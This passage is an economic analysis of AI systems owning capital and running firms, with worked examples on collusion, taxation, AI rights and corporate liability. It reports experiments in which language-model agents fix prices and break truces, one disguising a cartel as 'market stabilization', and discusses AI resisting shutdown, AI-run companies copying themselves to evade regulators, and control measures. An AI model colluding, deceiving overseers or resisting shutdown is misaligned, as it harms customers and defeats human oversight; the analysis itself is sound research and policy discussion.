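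The landowners' decline also suggests a simple calculation. Suppose people start with all the capital and lose 1 per cent of their share to AI owners in each round of investment, perhaps because AI managers keep some of the profit. After n rounds, people have 0.99^n of the total, which is about half after 69 rounds. If they lose half their share each time, they have less than 1 per cent after seven rounds. Faster growth shortens each round, so people's share falls sooner.

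The calculation leaves out any capital that flows back to people. If AI owners also lost 3 per cent of their share to people in each round, through taxes, bad deals or theft, people's share would settle at 75 per cent. So a small leak does not make people's decline inevitable. The outcome depends on how the two flows compare, and nobody knows how large either would be.

The aristocracy is also an imperfect parallel. The descendants of many British peers are still rich, but the peers were a tiny fraction of Europe's 3 or 4 million nobles in the 18th century, and it is less clear how the rest fared. More importantly, a landowner in 1800 could not hire a thousand engineers and be sure they would work only for his benefit. If developers learn to build AI systems that reliably serve their owners, people with nine-tenths of the capital could have nine-tenths of the AI systems working to preserve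 their share. Otherwise, people could lose capital through every AI manager they employ.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour will make existing powers more effective and harder to dislodge. This seems to contradict the landowners' story, but both could be right. The Industrial Revolution made capital more important and also changed who owned most of it.

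People might do better to hold on to fixed resources, as Korinek's model of people and machines suggests. But Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5 per cent of world income goes to natural resources. They expect this share to rise eventually, perhaps to 100 per cent once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but it may stay low for a long time. While it does, people who had kept only land and minerals would receive a small share of that income.

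### What could hold AI owners back

Competition may leave AI owners little income from their work to reinvest. Suppose an AI system does a job for 100 a day and costs 10 a day to run. If anyone can start another copy, rivals can undercut each other until the price is close to 10, which leaves the system almost nothing to save. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that competition would push the wages of minds that can be copied down to about the cost of running them.

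Copying would not help people who live on wages. As Kulveit points out, using an AI system for one more task costs only as much as starting another copy, and that could also become the most anyone would pay a person for the task. Income would then go to whoever owned what remained scarce, such as computers, power stations and land. Copying therefore makes it hard for AI systems to acquire capital by working, but those that already have some can still earn returns on it. If only the developer may copy the system, the price can stay above 10, but the extra money goes to the developer.

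Some AI owners would also hold wealth that loses value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used to run AI lose 30 per cent of their value a year. An owner with 100 of these chips, worth 1 each, that rents them out for 37 a year must reinvest 30 of that to keep its wealth at 100. A human owner of the same chips would have to do the same, so this makes AI owners' wealth grow more slowly than people's only if AI owners hold a larger share of their wealth in computers.

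AI owners also become outdated. If newer models invest better, an older owner could hire one, but the newer model might keep some of the profit for itself. The owner could instead let a newer model replace it, but that model might have different goals. Human families have a similar problem with their heirs, though usually only once a generation.

An AI owner must also begin with something that it may legally keep, or that nobody can take back. If Fagan is right about present company law, the parent company is entitled to whatever its AI system earns. People can also still move Truth Terminal's coins. Suppose an AI owner secured control of $1 million while people owned $500 trillion. If its wealth grew 5 percentage points a year faster than theirs, it would take about 400 years to catch up. With a 15-point gap, it would take about 134 years. Taxes and limits on what AI systems may hold could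 make this take longer.

An AI manager that nobody can dismiss could skip most of this. If such managers gained control of firms with 1 per cent of the world's capital, they would have the share that the first calculation starts from without having saved anything. They could increase that share by taking over more firms, even if their wealth grew no faster than people's.

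## Predicting prices and competition between AI-owned firms

An AI system that took over two competing firms would have no reason to let them undercut each other. If the firms had separate AI owners, the result would depend on how much those owners cared about each other's profits. Economists describe this with the profit weight, the value a firm's decision-maker places on a rival's profit relative to the firm's own. At a weight of 0, the decision-maker ignores the rival's profit, and at 1 it values both equally.

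### Two firms in one market

Suppose a second firm starts selling the invented firm's product. A unit still costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the outputs that the two firms choose. If firm 1 has a profit weight of k, it maximises

(90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁ + k × (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₂.

An extra unit earns firm 1 a margin of 90 − q₁ − q₂. It also lowers the price by 1, which costs firm 1 q₁ and firm 2 q₂. Firm 1 counts only a fraction k of its rival's loss, so it expands until

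90 − q₁ − q₂ = q₁ + k × q₂.

If both firms have the same weight, each makes 90 / (3 + k) units.

| Profit weight | Total output | Price | Profit of each firm | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 51.4 | 48.6 | 992 | 1,322 |
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 1,012.50 | 1,012.50 |

At a weight of 1, the price returns to 55, the same as when the invented firm had no competitor. Compared with a weight of 0, the firms together gain 225 and customers lose 787.50.

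Shareholders can create a profit weight without anyone planning it. Suppose a fund owns half of each firm, and two other investors each own the other half of one firm. If firm 1's manager gives each shareholder influence in proportion to their shares, the manager maximises

½ × (½ × profit 1 + ½ × profit 2) + ½ × (½ × profit 1) = ½ × profit 1 + ¼ × profit 2.

Firm 2's profit counts half as much as firm 1's, so the weight is 0.5 and the price is 48.6.

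### Funds that own competing airlines

Large investment funds often hold shares in several competitors, which economists call common ownership. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, examined American airlines. By their measure, common ownership raises the industry's concentration by ten times the amount that competition authorities presume likely to enhance market power. They also found that fares on a given route tended to rise when common ownership did. Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, describes this as potentially the first empirical evidence that such ownership reduces competition.

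The economists Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone dispute the finding. They argue that the airlines' passenger shares, not their ownership, produce the measure's correlation with fares. The measure combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of the passengers, so it can change on a route even if ownership stays the same. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu have replied that the tests behind this criticism do not establish it.

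It is also unclear how a fund would get an airline to compete less. Suppose a fund owns 5 per cent of each of two firms, and 1,000 small investors per firm share the rest equally. The rule that gave a weight of 0.5 now gives about 0.73, because none of the small investors has much influence. Few people would expect a 5 per cent shareholder to have that much effect on prices. Something would have to make the managers act in the fund's interests, perhaps the way the company pays them.

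Later evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* found that fares rose with common ownership within the airline industry but fell with common ownership across industries. This fits a model in which firms in other industries gain when airlines sell more, which gives shareholders who also own those firms a reason to want cheap flights. Fares fell with common ownership by the three biggest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, but rose with common ownership by other shareholders. An AI owner with shares in every industry might therefore want lower prices than one that owned only airlines.

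The airline debate is mostly about whether small shareholders can influence managers. That influence would be unnecessary if one AI system set the fares of two airlines, or if their AI managers shared a goal. Doubts about whether funds influence managers therefore offer little reassurance about airlines run by AI.

### Identical goals and shared goals

The profit weight between two copies of a model depends on their goals, so it isn't always 1. If each copy wants its own firm's bank balance to be as large as possible, the weight is 0, because their goals conflict despite having the same wording, like those of two chess players who both want to win. If both want as much money as possible to go to building telescopes, no matter which firm pays, the weight is 1.

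Firms with a weight of 0 can still keep the price at 55 by colluding, which means limiting competition for their mutual profit. Each makes 22.5 units and earns 1,012.50. If one cheats, its best choice is 33.75 units, which earns it 1,139 and leaves its rival with 759. If the rival then goes back to 30 units for good, each firm earns 900 from the next period on. The cheat gains about 127 once and loses 112.50 in every later period, so cheating doesn't pay if the firm's discount rate is below about 89 per cent per period. Nearly all firms that set prices every day would be patient enough to keep colluding, as long as they expected to stay in business and could see each other cheat.

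Owners with a shared goal don't need the threat of punishment to keep them from cheating. Cheating would bring one firm 127 more and cost the other 253, leaving 126 less for telescopes. Neither owner would cheat even if it could do so secretly, or on the last day before its firm closed.

Investigators can use this to tell the two apart. Suppose firm 2's costs rise to 20 per unit. If the firms compete, firm 1 earns 1,111 and firm 2 earns 544. Owners with a shared goal would close firm 2 and earn 2,025 from firm 1 alone. A firm that cared only about its own profit wouldn't agree to close for less than 544. If firms keep giving up profit to a rival and get nothing in return, they may have an owner or a goal in common.

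Customers can be worse off when AI owners share a goal that includes them than when selfish firms compete. Two AI owners that wanted the largest possible total profit but also valued each unit sold at 20 would charge 45, the same price as a single owner with that goal. Two selfish competitors would charge 40. Customers would do better than under competition only if the AI owners valued each unit sold at more than 30.

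AI systems might also cooperate for selfish reasons in ways that people cannot. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that can read each other's source code. Suppose each firm runs a program that sets its output at 22.5 units if the rival's program is identical and at 30 if it isn't. If one firm switches to any other program, its rival will make 30 units, and the firm that switched can earn at most 900 instead of 1,012.50. Neither firm therefore gains by switching, even if they meet only once. The arrangement works only if each firm can check that its rival runs the program it has revealed.

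Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a developer sells competing firms AI agents that are good at keeping prices high. In the example, each firm would gain 112.50 per period if both used such agents. The developer could charge for this gain, and the firms would never have to speak to each other.

### Pricing experiments

Much of the research on collusion by AI began with experiments that Emilio Calvano and co-authors published in 2020. Two programs repeatedly set prices against each other using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions earn the most over time. Without being told to collude, they learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a price cut with several rounds of low prices. The training took a very long time, which made some economists doubt that firms would use such programs. Hadfield and Koh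 cite a study of German petrol stations as evidence that pricing algorithms have also raised prices outside the laboratory.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two AI agents based on GPT-4 in charge of competing firms for 300 periods. The agents could see up to 100 periods of past prices and their own sales and profits, and they wrote notes for their next turn. They could not communicate, and nobody told them that the competitor was an AI system. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts asked the agent to maximise long-run profit, but one added that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales.

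Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Without the reminder about sales, prices were higher still, and total profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned. When an agent with the reminder competed against one without it, the agent with the reminder charged less and earned more. An owner might therefore choose the prompt with the reminder, although both firms earn less if both owners do so than if neither does.

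The agents may have set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected the agents' behaviour, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices than it had with its original notes.

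The problem has persisted with better models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt without the reminder. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. According to the paper, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have already adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

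Agents can also collude by dividing up products. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) gave language-model agents several products and let them choose quantities, as in the two-firm example. The agents split the market between them. Suppose the two firms can sell two unrelated products, each with the same demand and cost as before. If they compete in both, each firm earns 900 + 900 = 1,800. If each sells only one and leaves the other to its rival, each earns 2,025, and customers pay 55 for each product.

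Small differences between firms can weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with open-source models in which similar agents raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase was only 10 per cent when one agent was more patient than the other, and 7 per cent when they had unequal access to data. Collusion also broke down when there were more competitors, or when language models competed against Q-learning programs. But it survived when one firm used a larger model than the other, because one agent led on price and the other followed. Rival firms run by copies of one model, with the same data and patience, would operate in close to the most favourable conditions for collusion.

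How a firm uses a model may matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer, so undercutting is especially tempting. Most of the standard learning programs they tested ended up charging close to cost. Language-model agents that read the full record of their rival's prices before setting a new price each period could keep prices high. Other agents worked from summaries of their own profits and only periodically chose a range of prices to draw from. When these agents faced each other, they moved towards the competitive price.

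When the researchers mixed these set-ups, prices sometimes didn't settle. One agent set a high price, its rival learned to charge a little less, and the first agent occasionally cut its price to win back customers before raising it again. Both firms' prices could stay above cost throughout. Bichler and colleagues conclude that inspecting a pricing agent's prompt and model isn't enough to predict what it will charge.

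This evidence is all about collusion for profit. The agents had instructions to earn money for separate firms, and none of the experiments tested two copies that shared a goal and knew about each other.

### Vending machines that compete

Andon Labs' tests come closer to real business because the agents can write to each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, several models run vending machines at the same location and exchange emails. How often models fix prices has varied a great deal from one model version to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

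In the arena, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5 never did. In its reasoning, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization". It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 still finished behind both other models.

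Of the next Claude Opus models, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, according to Andon Labs, while Opus 5.5 never took part in one. In four games between Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, none colluded. Their average balances were 12, 27 and 25 per cent lower, respectively, than when each model ran a machine alone, which suggests that competition reduced what they could earn.

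Models that agreed to fix prices often broke the agreement. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol and two rivals all bought drinks at $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

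The instructions may explain some of this, since each model had to make more money than the others, according to TechRepublic. A firm that cares only about its lead over its rivals has a profit weight of −1, because it values a rival's loss as much as its own gain. If both firms in the two-firm example had this weight, each would produce 45 units and the price would fall to 10, the cost of a unit. In practice, such a firm might well persuade its rivals to charge high prices and then undercut them, as Sol did.

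These games therefore show no sign that AI systems favour one another simply because they are AI systems, but they are a poor test because the competitors were different models with opposing instructions. A better test would give copies of one model a common goal and a chance to undercut each other in secret. If the copies still did not undercut each other, fear of a price war could not be the reason, because nobody could detect a price cut.

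### Whether AI buyers prefer AI sellers

AI systems may also choose what to buy, and there is some evidence that they prefer offers written by other AI systems. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and co-authors asked language models to choose between two items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The items included consumer products, scientific papers and films. The models tended to choose the item with the machine-written description, and did so more often than human judges. The human comparison matters because the machine-written descriptions might have been better.

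A moderate bias against human-owned firms could cost them a lot. Suppose a human owns one of the two firms and an AI owns the other, and AI buyers will pay 9 less for a unit from the human-owned firm. The AI-owned firm then sells 33 units at 43, while the human-owned firm sells 24 units at 34. The human-owned firm's profit drops from 900 to 576, and its rival's rises to 1,089.

But the experiment tested the effect of who wrote the description, not who owned the seller. A human-owned firm could cheaply have a language model rewrite its advertisements, which might remove the whole disadvantage. Small sellers who didn't know about the bias, or couldn't afford the models that buyers' agents preferred, would still lose sales.

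A shared goal would give AI buyers a better reason to favour AI sellers. Suppose an AI-owned firm sells a unit for 40 that cost 10 to make. If the buyer wants the same thing as the seller's owner, the seller's profit of 30 isn't lost to it. With a profit weight of k, the unit really costs the buyer

40 − 30 × k,

which is 25 at a weight of 0.5 and 10 at a weight of 1. A human-owned firm with the same production costs would have to sell at cost just to match the AI-owned firm, and rewriting its advertisements would not help.

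AI buyers' mistakes can affect prices for everyone. Hadfield and Koh point out that these mistakes don't distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If millions of shoppers use copies of the same model, their mistakes will not be independent. A slight preference for one marketplace, or a trick that fools one copy, could shift a large part of demand at once.

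### How AI could make prices lower

AI could also make markets more competitive by making it cheaper to start a firm. With n independent firms in the example, the price is

10 + 90 / (n + 1),

and each firm earns (90 / (n + 1))² before any fixed costs. If staying in business costs each firm 900 a year, there is room for two firms and the price is 40. If AI managers reduce that cost to 81, there is room for nine and the price falls to 19.

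This depends on the new firms being independent. If each of the nine put a weight of 0.5 on every other firm's profit, the price would be about 42, slightly higher than with two independent firms. At a weight of 1 it would be 55, however many firms there were. A regulator would learn little about competition from counting firms if copies of one model with a shared goal ran most of them.

A firm that enters a market cheaply may still fail, as the losses in Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench suggest. Hadfield and Koh see reasons to expect fewer and larger firms instead. Human organisations are limited in size partly because people can pass on only so much information, whereas AI agents can share it almost instantly. A firm's AI agents may also produce data that make them better at their work, so the firm with the most output could have the lowest costs.

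Better search by AI buyers is another reason to expect lower prices. An AI agent can check every seller, while a person may visit only two shops. Suppose both firms charge 40 and sell 30 units each. If buyers compare every price, a firm that cuts its price to 39 can sell to all of them. It sells 61 units and earns 1,769 instead of 900 until its rival responds. However, if sellers can see prices as easily as buyers can, the rival may respond within seconds, so the firm has less to gain from the cut.

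AI buyers could also bargain harder. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI adviser deliberately biases its recommendations to make a monopolist lower its price. Suppose the original firm is again the only seller, and every customer's AI agent refuses to recommend its product above 30. The firm can then sell 70 units at 30 and earn 1,400, which is less than 2,025 but more than it would earn by selling nothing. Customers' gain rises from about 1,010 to 2,450.

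Buyers' agents might hold prices down without planning to. Fish and colleagues also had two language-model agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. When the prompt mentioned that lower bids lead to lower payments, the agents often bid well below what the item was worth to them, and each made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of that value. The average was 0.6 per cent when the prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often. Low bids like these would benefit people if the agents were buying for them, but would hurt people who sold energy to AI owners.

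One independent competitor can do a lot to protect customers. Suppose nine AI-owned firms share a goal and charge 55. If a tenth firm enters with the same costs and cares only about its own profit, the nine respond as if they were a single rival, and the price falls to 40. The newcomer earns 900, as much as the other nine combined, so it has a strong reason to enter. But it needs energy and computers, and the nine firms' owners can refuse to supply it if they also control those resources.

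## Comparing rules for AI ownership

Governments could ban AI ownership, tax it, limit it or give it legal protection. The best rule depends partly on facts, such as how much new capital AI owners would build, and partly on the moral question of whether an AI owner's spending does anybody any good.

### Whose welfare counts

In the earlier example, the economy produces 100, with 85 for people and 15 for AI owners. Suppose it would produce only 80 without the capital that the AI owners built. A 50 per cent tax on their income might lead them to build less. If they built half as much, output would be 90 and they would earn 7.5 before tax. They would keep 3.75, and people would have the remaining 86.25.

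Let m be the value of one unit of spending by an AI owner, compared with one unit of spending by a person.

| Rule | People | AI owners | Total value if m = 0 | Total value if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI ownership | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| AI ownership with the tax | 86.25 | 3.75 | 86.25 | 90 |
| AI ownership without the tax | 85 | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The tax is the best choice for someone who counts only people, and it remains so until m, the weight given to AI owners relative to people, reaches 1/9 (about 0.11). Above that, including when AI owners count equally, leaving them untaxed is better. If the tax didn't discourage any building, it would be better for any m below 1. The ban comes last only because these AI owners added to output. If they had taken over capital that people already owned, a ban would have left people with the full 100.

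There are two reasons m might be zero. An AI system may have no welfare, meaning that nothing is good or bad for it, however skilfully it pursues its goals. Or it may have welfare but spend its money on things that do it no good, such as telescopes. But if an AI owner spent its 15 on malaria nets, people would benefit, and every unit should count in full.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that a claim to be counted the way people are requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences. They think today's AI systems have no such claim because the systems are probably not conscious, and any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind, partly because they run as swarms of copies. Others disagree about how soon this could change. *Towards a Theory of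 AI Personhood* (2025) cites an argument by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that certain AI systems should receive moral consideration by 2030.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) is about systems that we could reasonably regard either as persons or as falling far short of personhood. If we give them full rights, we may sacrifice people's interests for things that have none, and if we don't, we may do serious wrong to beings that deserve better. One response is to average over the possibilities. With a 10 per cent chance that m is 1 and a 90 per cent chance that it is 0, the average is 0.1 and the tax in the table is still slightly better. If the chance that m is 1 rises to 12 per cent, the tax is slightly worse. So people who agree on all the economics could still recommend different taxes because of a small disagreement about consciousness.

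The value of m could also be greater than 1. Philosophers call a being a "utility monster" if it gets so much welfare from resources that maximizing total welfare would mean giving it everything. If m were 2, moving 10 from people to AI owners would raise the total by 10. Hoel and Aguirre recommend building "qualiaphobic" systems, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This would keep m near zero, but it would be hard to confirm that the approach had worked.

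### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

One argument for AI ownership works even if m is zero. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, because this would make people safer.

They start from present law, under which AI companies own their systems. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system, if it can plan, has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals after a shutdown. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. Here is an example with invented payoffs, people's first:

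| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay peaceful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, people get 5 by attacking and 4 by staying peaceful. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

Now suppose peace also allows trade worth 0.5 a year to each side, starting next year. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, endless trade is worth 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 today. Mutual peace is then worth 14 to each side, while a successful attack is still worth 5, because the attacker has nobody left to trade with.

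Trade doesn't remove the danger completely, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If p is the chance that the other side stays peaceful, peace is worth 14 × p and attacking is worth 1 + 4 × p, so peace is better if p is above 10 per cent. If trade were worth only 0.1 a year, p would have to be above 50 per cent. More valuable trade therefore reduces how much the two sides have to trust each other.

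Contract rights matter in this argument because they make trade possible between parties that don't trust each other. Courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. But a contract not to attack would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

Other legal changes would achieve less. Punishment is a weak threat to a system that already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down helps one side at the other's expense. Suppose this right raises the AI's payoff by 2 and lowers people's payoff by 2, because they have to keep a less useful system. Without trade, mutual peace then gives people 2 and the AI 6. The AI no longer gains by attacking peaceful people, but people now gain 3 by attacking a peaceful AI, up from 1. Salib and Goldstein add that people couldn't credibly promise to respect such a right as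 AI systems became more capable.

The argument is partly about growth, because each exchange leaves both sides better off and the gains build up. Salib and Goldstein have since argued more directly that AI systems with economic rights would make the economy grow faster. A system that keeps some of what it earns has a reason to look for the work where it is most useful. This reasoning is less persuasive if developers can build systems that work just as hard without pay, which Hadfield and Koh think is possible in principle.

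### What could go wrong with AI rights

Trade can keep the peace only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AI becomes better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can either earn 1,000 from research or answer 20 customer calls, while a person can answer 10. Each call the AI answers costs it 50 in lost research income, so it gains by paying a person anything less than 50 a call. But a person can earn close to that only while AI labour is scarce, because extra copies that cost 2 an hour to run would push the person's pay down to 1 an hour.

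People could also lose almost everything without anyone breaking the law. If AI owners' wealth kept growing faster than people's, AI owners would eventually hold most of the capital, even if every purchase were voluntary. In Korinek's model, denying machines property rights is one of only three conditions that protect people, but Salib and Goldstein would grant those rights.

Accumulation of wealth by AI owners might also threaten the peace. In the example, people prefer peace because it is worth 14 to them. If they expect AI owners to end up with nearly everything, peace may be worth only 3 to them, and they would do better to attack while they still can. An AI system that became strong enough to win with few losses might also get 20 from an attack, which is more than it would get from trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not solve every problem and consider adding legal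 duties. An AI system that owns property can at least pay damages if it breaches them.

Some people want to go further. The online essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AIs self-ownership and many of the other rights of human adults, as an alternative to "AI control", which tries to stop misaligned systems from getting enough autonomy to cause a catastrophe. Others oppose any such rights. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, 2024) warns that they could protect today's AI industry from legal accountability. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) objects that rights are by nature a freedom from control, so granting them to AI means losing some control over it.

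### Companies with nobody to imprison

Hoel and Aguirre expect AI systems to get many of these rights indirectly, by running companies. Courts and legislators have given companies a long list of rights over several centuries, and an AI system that runs a company in effect gains those rights. Hoel points out that these include the right to spend money to influence elections.

*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario in which thousands of "machine corporations", or M-corps, register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and sets up new companies to hold those assets.

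*Human Indignity* (2018) quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who pointed out that in some places forming a company takes as little as an hour and seventy dollars. If copies of a program run companies in three countries, a court order against one company leaves the other two untouched. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats AI-run companies as less of a concern because governments can dissolve the companies they create. This is a good answer for a single company, but it is less reassuring if the same software can form another before the hearing ends.

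Gathering evidence could be difficult too. Whether a company is guilty of a crime often depends on what its employees intended. Prosecutors would have to look for an M-corp's intentions in records of its reasoning, which could run to millions of documents and might be unreadable to people. They would also have nobody to send to prison, so the harshest penalty would be a fine or dissolution.

### Fines that a company cannot pay

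Suppose an offence gains a company 10. The authorities catch 20 per cent of offenders and fine them 100, so the expected fine is 20 and the offence doesn't pay. But a company with limited liability can lose only what it has. If it has assets of 15, and pays out the gain before anyone catches it, it expects to lose

0.2 × 15 = 3.

It therefore expects a net gain of 7. Raising the fine to 1,000 makes no difference, because the company still can't pay more than 15. The threat would work if the company had at least 50 in assets, since 0.2 × 50 = 10, or if the authorities caught more than two-thirds of offenders.

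A human who owned and ran the same company would have more to lose. If this person would give up 60 to avoid prison, a 20 per cent chance of a prison sentence adds 12 to the expected loss, for a total of 15. The threat of prison therefore matters most when a company has few assets, and M-corps could have very few.

Large assets may not be enough either. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) quotes the writer Harari, who fears that an AI chief executive would treat bankruptcy as death and "be willing to do anything to avoid that fate". A company about to fail has little left to lose to a fine, and an offence might save it. If the AI has copies in other companies, bankruptcy may matter much less to it.

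### Whether a paid figurehead would defeat the rule

Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as that human. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee starts from a similar principle, that anyone who runs a firm should be subject to duty and accountability.

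This might be less of a problem if the figurehead understands the risk. Suppose the company with assets of 15 needs a figurehead, who would give up 60 to avoid prison. The figurehead would then want at least 12 to accept a 20 per cent chance of prison. The company would gain 10 from the offence but expect to lose 15, made up of 3 in assets and 12 in pay to the figurehead, so it wouldn't commit the offence.

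The rule stops working in this example if any of the following is true:

- The figurehead underestimates the risk. Someone who thinks the chance of prison is 5 per cent will accept 3, and the company comes out 4 ahead.
- One person fronts for many companies. If 100 companies each commit the offence, their figurehead is almost certain to go to prison, but may still accept 60 in total. That is only 0.60 per company.
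- The law punishes only people who knew about the offence. A figurehead who reads nothing then runs no risk and can charge almost nothing.

A limit on how many companies each person can represent would deal with the second problem. The law could deal with the third by punishing failure to supervise, but this may be unfair to people who try to supervise. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a person who is liable for an AI agent's acts but isn't present for them, because the agent works too fast for anyone to supervise each one. The agent may also have made copies of itself that this person doesn't know about. Few sensible people would accept unlimited responsibility under these conditions, so a strict rule might leave companies to choose between slower AI systems and reckless figureheads.

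Even a figurehead who deters crime may have no say in how the company spends its profit. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes hypothetical companies in which people mostly carry out an AI system's instructions and are needed only because the law requires them. Such a company would have an AI owner even though its human signatures were genuine.

Registers of owners can also miss AI control. The Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Beneficial Ownership Regulations 2023* allow only a natural person to be a company's ultimate beneficial owner. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, considers companies that a person registers but leaves under AI control. The register could then name a real person who isn't in charge. A better test, which a figurehead would probably fail, would be for regulators to ask the named person, without warning, to pause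 the system, change its instructions and move some money to another account, all without the system's help.

Markovic lists several other measures that Hoel and Aguirre support, including a national registry that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor. They would also ban AI reasoning that people can't read, and they suggest new anti-money-laundering standards that could cut M-corps off from banks. A registry would make it harder for one person to front for a hundred companies unnoticed, but these measures would be much less useful against systems that hold cryptocurrency and never register.

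### Many thin companies and one shared defect

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines how limited liability would work for AI entities that cost almost nothing to create. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), owners could avoid paying for harm by splitting their activity among many companies that each hold little capital.

Imagine a group with assets of 100 and five chances to commit the offence above. As a single company, it would gain 50 by taking all five. But there is a 67 per cent chance that the authorities would catch at least one offence, and one fine would take everything, so it expects to lose 67. If the group splits into five companies with 20 each, it still gains 50 and expects to lose only

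5 × 0.2 × 20 = 20.

Zucca would address this by adding up liability across all entities under common control. In the example, the group would again stand to lose all 100. But the remedy depends on what counts as common control. Two copies of a model with a shared goal might act together even if neither controls the other and no person controls both.

Splitting is the owners' decision, but companies may share a weakness that none of them chose. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing harm of 100. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail each year. If every company pays 2 into a pool, it can cover 20 failures, which is enough in more than 99 years out of 100. But if all the companies use the same model, a single defect may make them all fail in the same year, causing harm of 100,000 when the pool holds only 2,000.

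Ordinary capital rules can miss such an event. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5 per cent standard, under which an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the shared defect causes harm one year in 250, companies could meet this standard without holding any capital against it. It would still cause average harm of 400 a year, and nobody would get a reward for preventing it.

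The model's developer is in the best position to prevent the harm. If the harm amounts to 400 a year and preventing it costs 300, a developer that bears 5 per cent of the harm saves only 20 a year by preventing it, so it does nothing. It would act only if it bore more than 75 per cent, or more than 97.5 per cent if prevention cost 390, which would still be worthwhile for society. Zucca concludes that developers should bear nearly all the loss that the companies using their models can't pay, and all the harm if nobody can observe their safety work. The 5 per cent figure is the minimum share of risk that lenders must keep when they bundle loans and sell them to investors. Zucca notes that this minimum serves a different purpose, but uses it to show how far current practice is from what would be needed.

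Developers would also need enough capital to pay, or they would have the same problem as the company with 15. A California law in force since January 2026 goes partway toward making developers liable. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. *How to Count AIs* similarly argues that a person who negligently creates a harmful system should not escape liability just because the harm came through a company.

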